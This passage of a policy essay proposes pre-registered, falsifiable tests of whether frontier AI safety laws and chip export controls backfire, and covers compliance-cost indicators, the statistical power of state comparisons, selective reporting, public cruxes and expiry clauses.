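| Outcome | Share of US revenue from frontier models that goes to developers less than five years old | Compliance spending as a share of revenue at developers earning $500 million to $2 billion |
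| Comparison | The same share for smaller models, which the laws do not cover | Developers earning over $20 billion |
| Threshold | Falls by 10 points more than for smaller models | At least 2%, and below 0.1% at the largest developers |
| Date | End of 2029 | End of 2028 |
| Data source | Company accounts | An independent accountant's survey |
| Result against the claim | Falls by no more than for smaller models | Below 0.5% |
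| Interests | Owns shares in AI start-ups | Owns shares in AI start-ups |

January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, is a poor dividing line for comparing compliance costs, because large developers already follow California's law and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. The accountant should therefore collect separate figures for 2026, 2027 and 2028.

The new laws will supply some of the information. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both provide for a public list of registered large developers. They also charge those developers pro rata shares of the cost of running the law, but don't specify what the shares are proportional to. The fee will burden companies just above the revenue threshold most if every developer pays the same amount, but not if it depends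 on revenue.

A supporter of the laws would object that new developers' share may fall because large models are becoming more expensive to train. Smaller models do not face the same increase, so the comparison does not remove this problem. The two sides could publish beforehand how much they expect training costs alone to reduce new developers' share, and count only a larger fall as backfire. The investor might object that companies that never start do not appear in anyone's accounts. The form could also count companies that raise money to train a frontier model and abandon the plan.

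Compliance costs are the better indicator because they have fewer possible causes, though high costs would establish only one step towards entrenchment. The likely objection is that companies will include safety work they would have done anyway, so the accountant could count only audit fees, state charges and staff time spent on documents the laws require.

### China's compute and chip output

It is too late to register a prediction about the export controls of 2022. A chip company could still register one about the November 2026 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad:

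| | Total compute | Domestic chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The November 2026 rule, as enforced | The same rule |
| Outcome | Compute available to Chinese companies, including rented and smuggled chips | Combined computing power of the AI chips that Chinese companies make in a year |
| Comparison | A forecast without the rule, which analysts from both sides publish in early 2027 | A forecast made in the same way |
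| Threshold | 30% above the forecast | Twice the forecast |
| Date | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Data source | Two research groups' estimates from chip sales and electricity use | Two research groups' estimates from factory capacity and tests of chips |
| Result against the claim | At or below the forecast | At or below the forecast |
| Interests | Sells chips to Chinese customers | Sells chips to Chinese customers |

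The company should have to specify which of the two outcomes it means, since they can move in opposite directions. The thresholds are high because the figures are unreliable. Chris McGuire's two scenarios for Huawei's production differed by a factor of two, so nobody could reliably detect a 10% change.

Supporters of the controls would object that Beijing might increase subsidies for other reasons, and that the rule would get the blame. The analysts could include all subsidies announced so far in their forecast and agree on how to adjust it for later ones. They would still disagree about whether a new subsidy was a response to the rule, so they should publish the result with and without the adjustment.

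The chip company would object that three years is too short for a new industry to mature. It could add a second date, such as 2033, but it should also name a result in 2029 that would make it less confident. Otherwise it could go on warning of backfire for seven years before any result could count against it.

### Money and job applications after warnings

The claim that warnings of doom feed AI hype, and Jensen Huang's opposite claim, can share a form. Here a researcher who raises money for work on AI's present harms fills it in:

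| | Funding | Job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Every warning of human extinction from AI that at least three of five named newspapers report | The same warnings |
| Outcome | New investment in AI companies over the next 90 days | Applications to AI companies over the next 14 days |
| Comparison | Other software companies | Other software companies |
| Threshold | Rises by 5% relative to the comparison | Rises by 5% relative to the comparison |
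| Date | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Data source | A commercial database of investments | Two large recruitment sites |
| Result against the claim | Falls by 5%, which would support Huang | Falls by 5%, which would support Huang |
| Interests | Competes with safety groups for grants | Competes with safety groups for grants |

The newspaper rule prevents the researcher from choosing the warnings after seeing what investors did. Huang would object that warnings often appear alongside impressive new models. The form could exclude any warning published within two weeks of a major release, as long as it listed the companies whose releases count.

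Critics of hype might object that warnings work gradually, so no single one has much effect. If so, their claim would be much harder to test this way, but they could register an experiment on investors instead. Neither test would show that extra money makes a catastrophe more likely, which is a separate step in their argument.

### Comparing states

Economists often study a state law by comparing how two groups changed, as Liu and colleagues did for the 2007 export rule. If the number of AI start-ups grew by 10% in states with a law and 15% in states without one, economists would estimate that the law reduced growth by five percentage points, assuming that both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast.

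Comparing states is a poor way to test frontier AI laws because the companies operate nationally. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard. A developer that writes a safety framework for New York also bears its cost when operating in Texas. If the laws hurt small developers everywhere, a comparison between states would find no difference and make the laws look harmless.

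Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) write in *State policy heterogeneity analyses* that such comparisons commonly assume that one state's law does not affect outcomes in another and that nobody reacts to a law before it takes effect. AI companies probably violate the second assumption too. New York had opened registration by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), so developers had reason to prepare before the law applied.

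A further problem is that companies lobby hardest to change bills in states that matter to them, and legislators may be keenest to regulate AI where the industry is growing fastest. The states with laws would then differ from the others before any law took effect.

Other laws can also interfere with the comparison. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 and set a new compliance date of 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect the same day, so Colorado cannot serve as a comparison state without new AI rules. Grouping it with the states that have frontier laws would mix different policies, which Rubinstein and colleagues warn can hide the effect of each.

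Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold avoids some of these problems, since both kinds operate nationally. But very few companies are that close to the threshold, and a company can choose to stay below it.

### Effects too small to detect

Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate the smallest effect it could reliably find. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the approximate formula is:

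smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × s × √(1/a + 1/b)

Here *s* is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much states differ, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of states with and without the law. With 25 states in each group, the answer is about 0.8 standard deviations, which Rubinstein and colleagues also report and call a large effect. With three states in one group and 47 in the other, it is 1.7 standard deviations.

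Suppose that states average 40 new AI start-ups a year per million people, with a standard deviation of 10. The law would have to eliminate about 17 of the 40 for researchers to detect the loss reliably. If it eliminated eight, or 20%, they would get a statistically significant result only about 27% of the time. A non-significant result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.73 ÷ 0.95, or 0.77, which would lower a listener's belief in this effect from 30% to only 25%.

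Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, tested common methods by adding invented policy effects to 18 years of real data on opioid deaths. The linear models correctly detected a small effect, equivalent to a 5% change in deaths, in only 4% to 11% of simulations. When there was no effect, the classic model falsely detected one up to 67% of the time, depending on how many states had the policy and how researchers calculated the margin of error. Someone looking for proof of backfire could therefore find it in a law that had no effect by choosing a bad method, which is another reason to register the method beforehand.

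The same arithmetic applies to the funding indicator. If investment relative to other software companies typically varies by 20% from one 90-day period to the next, detecting a 5% effect takes (2.8 × 20 ÷ 5)², or about 125 separate periods, which is 31 years of data. If job applications vary by 10% over 14 days, about 32 periods would be enough, so the researcher should make applications the main indicator.

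### Manipulation and selective reporting

Companies can influence an indicator once they know that legislators are watching it. A developer that opposes audits could hire the most expensive auditor. A large developer that wants to seem less dominant could license its technology to a nominally independent newcomer. Chinese officials could exaggerate chip production to make the controls look pointless. Using figures from people who gain nothing either way helps, as does pairing indicators that are hard to distort at the same time, such as chip production and factories' purchases of materials.

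An advocate can also register many indicators and publicise only the one that turns out well. With ten independent indicators that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Each registration form should name one main indicator, and its author should have to report the results of all the others too.

Medical journals can refuse to publish unregistered trials, but nobody can stop a lobbyist from predicting backfire without registering the prediction first. A legislative committee could ask every witness who predicts backfire to submit, with their testimony, a form stating what would count as backfire. It could then publish the forms together so that everyone could see which predictions came with a test.

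### Stating cruxes in public

People can also fix in advance what would change their own decisions. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo proposes that people facing complicated decisions publicly state their cruxes, the beliefs those decisions depend on. Later, they would either acknowledge that events have disproved those beliefs or announce that their cruxes have changed. He prefers individuals to do this in their own names, because group statements tend to produce "accountability sinks".

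He gives the example of Anthropic, arguing that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to advance AI capabilities, the company's staff and the safety community could have responded better when it began advancing them. Anthropic's March 2023 statement on the subject came from the company as a whole and didn't specify a level of capability, so nobody could tell which model broke it.

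Ngo also offers a standard for his own work. He thinks research is robustly valuable if people of high integrity do it with the aim of deep scientific understanding, and he invites readers to notice whether he sticks to this standard or explains any change. The invitation is useful, but the standard is hard to check because people who disagree with him may also disagree about who has integrity.

His proposal would be most useful for arguments like the one about overhang. Ngo calls that argument unfalsifiable because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". Someone who relies on it could state how quickly the supply of chips would have to grow before they abandoned the argument.

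A researcher who states a crux and later admits that events have disproved it may look less reliable than a colleague who never stated one. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by asking every applicant for cruxes and counting honest revisions in the applicant's favour.

### Reviews and expiry dates

Legislatures can write a review into the law. New York's responsible office must report every year from January 2028, and Illinois's from January 2029. Like California's reports, these do not have to examine competition, so they might never test the entrenchment claim. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring figures on compliance costs and new developers.

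A law may also change before anyone can evaluate it. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act became law in 2024, that legislators amended it in 2026 and that it will take full effect only in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only gave Brussels more time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A 2024 prediction about the Act's effects by 2027 would have tested a law only partly in force. Each form should therefore specify which amendments would cancel the prediction.

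Legislators have to reconsider a law when it is due to expire, but they don't have to consult the evidence. Congress gave the 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons a ten-year limit and ordered a study of its effects within 30 months. The study came too early to settle much, partly because people could still own and sell weapons made before the ban. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004. A frontier AI law with an expiry date would need its main evaluation shortly before the vote on renewal. The thresholds would have to be public years earlier, before either side knew which result it would want to dismiss.
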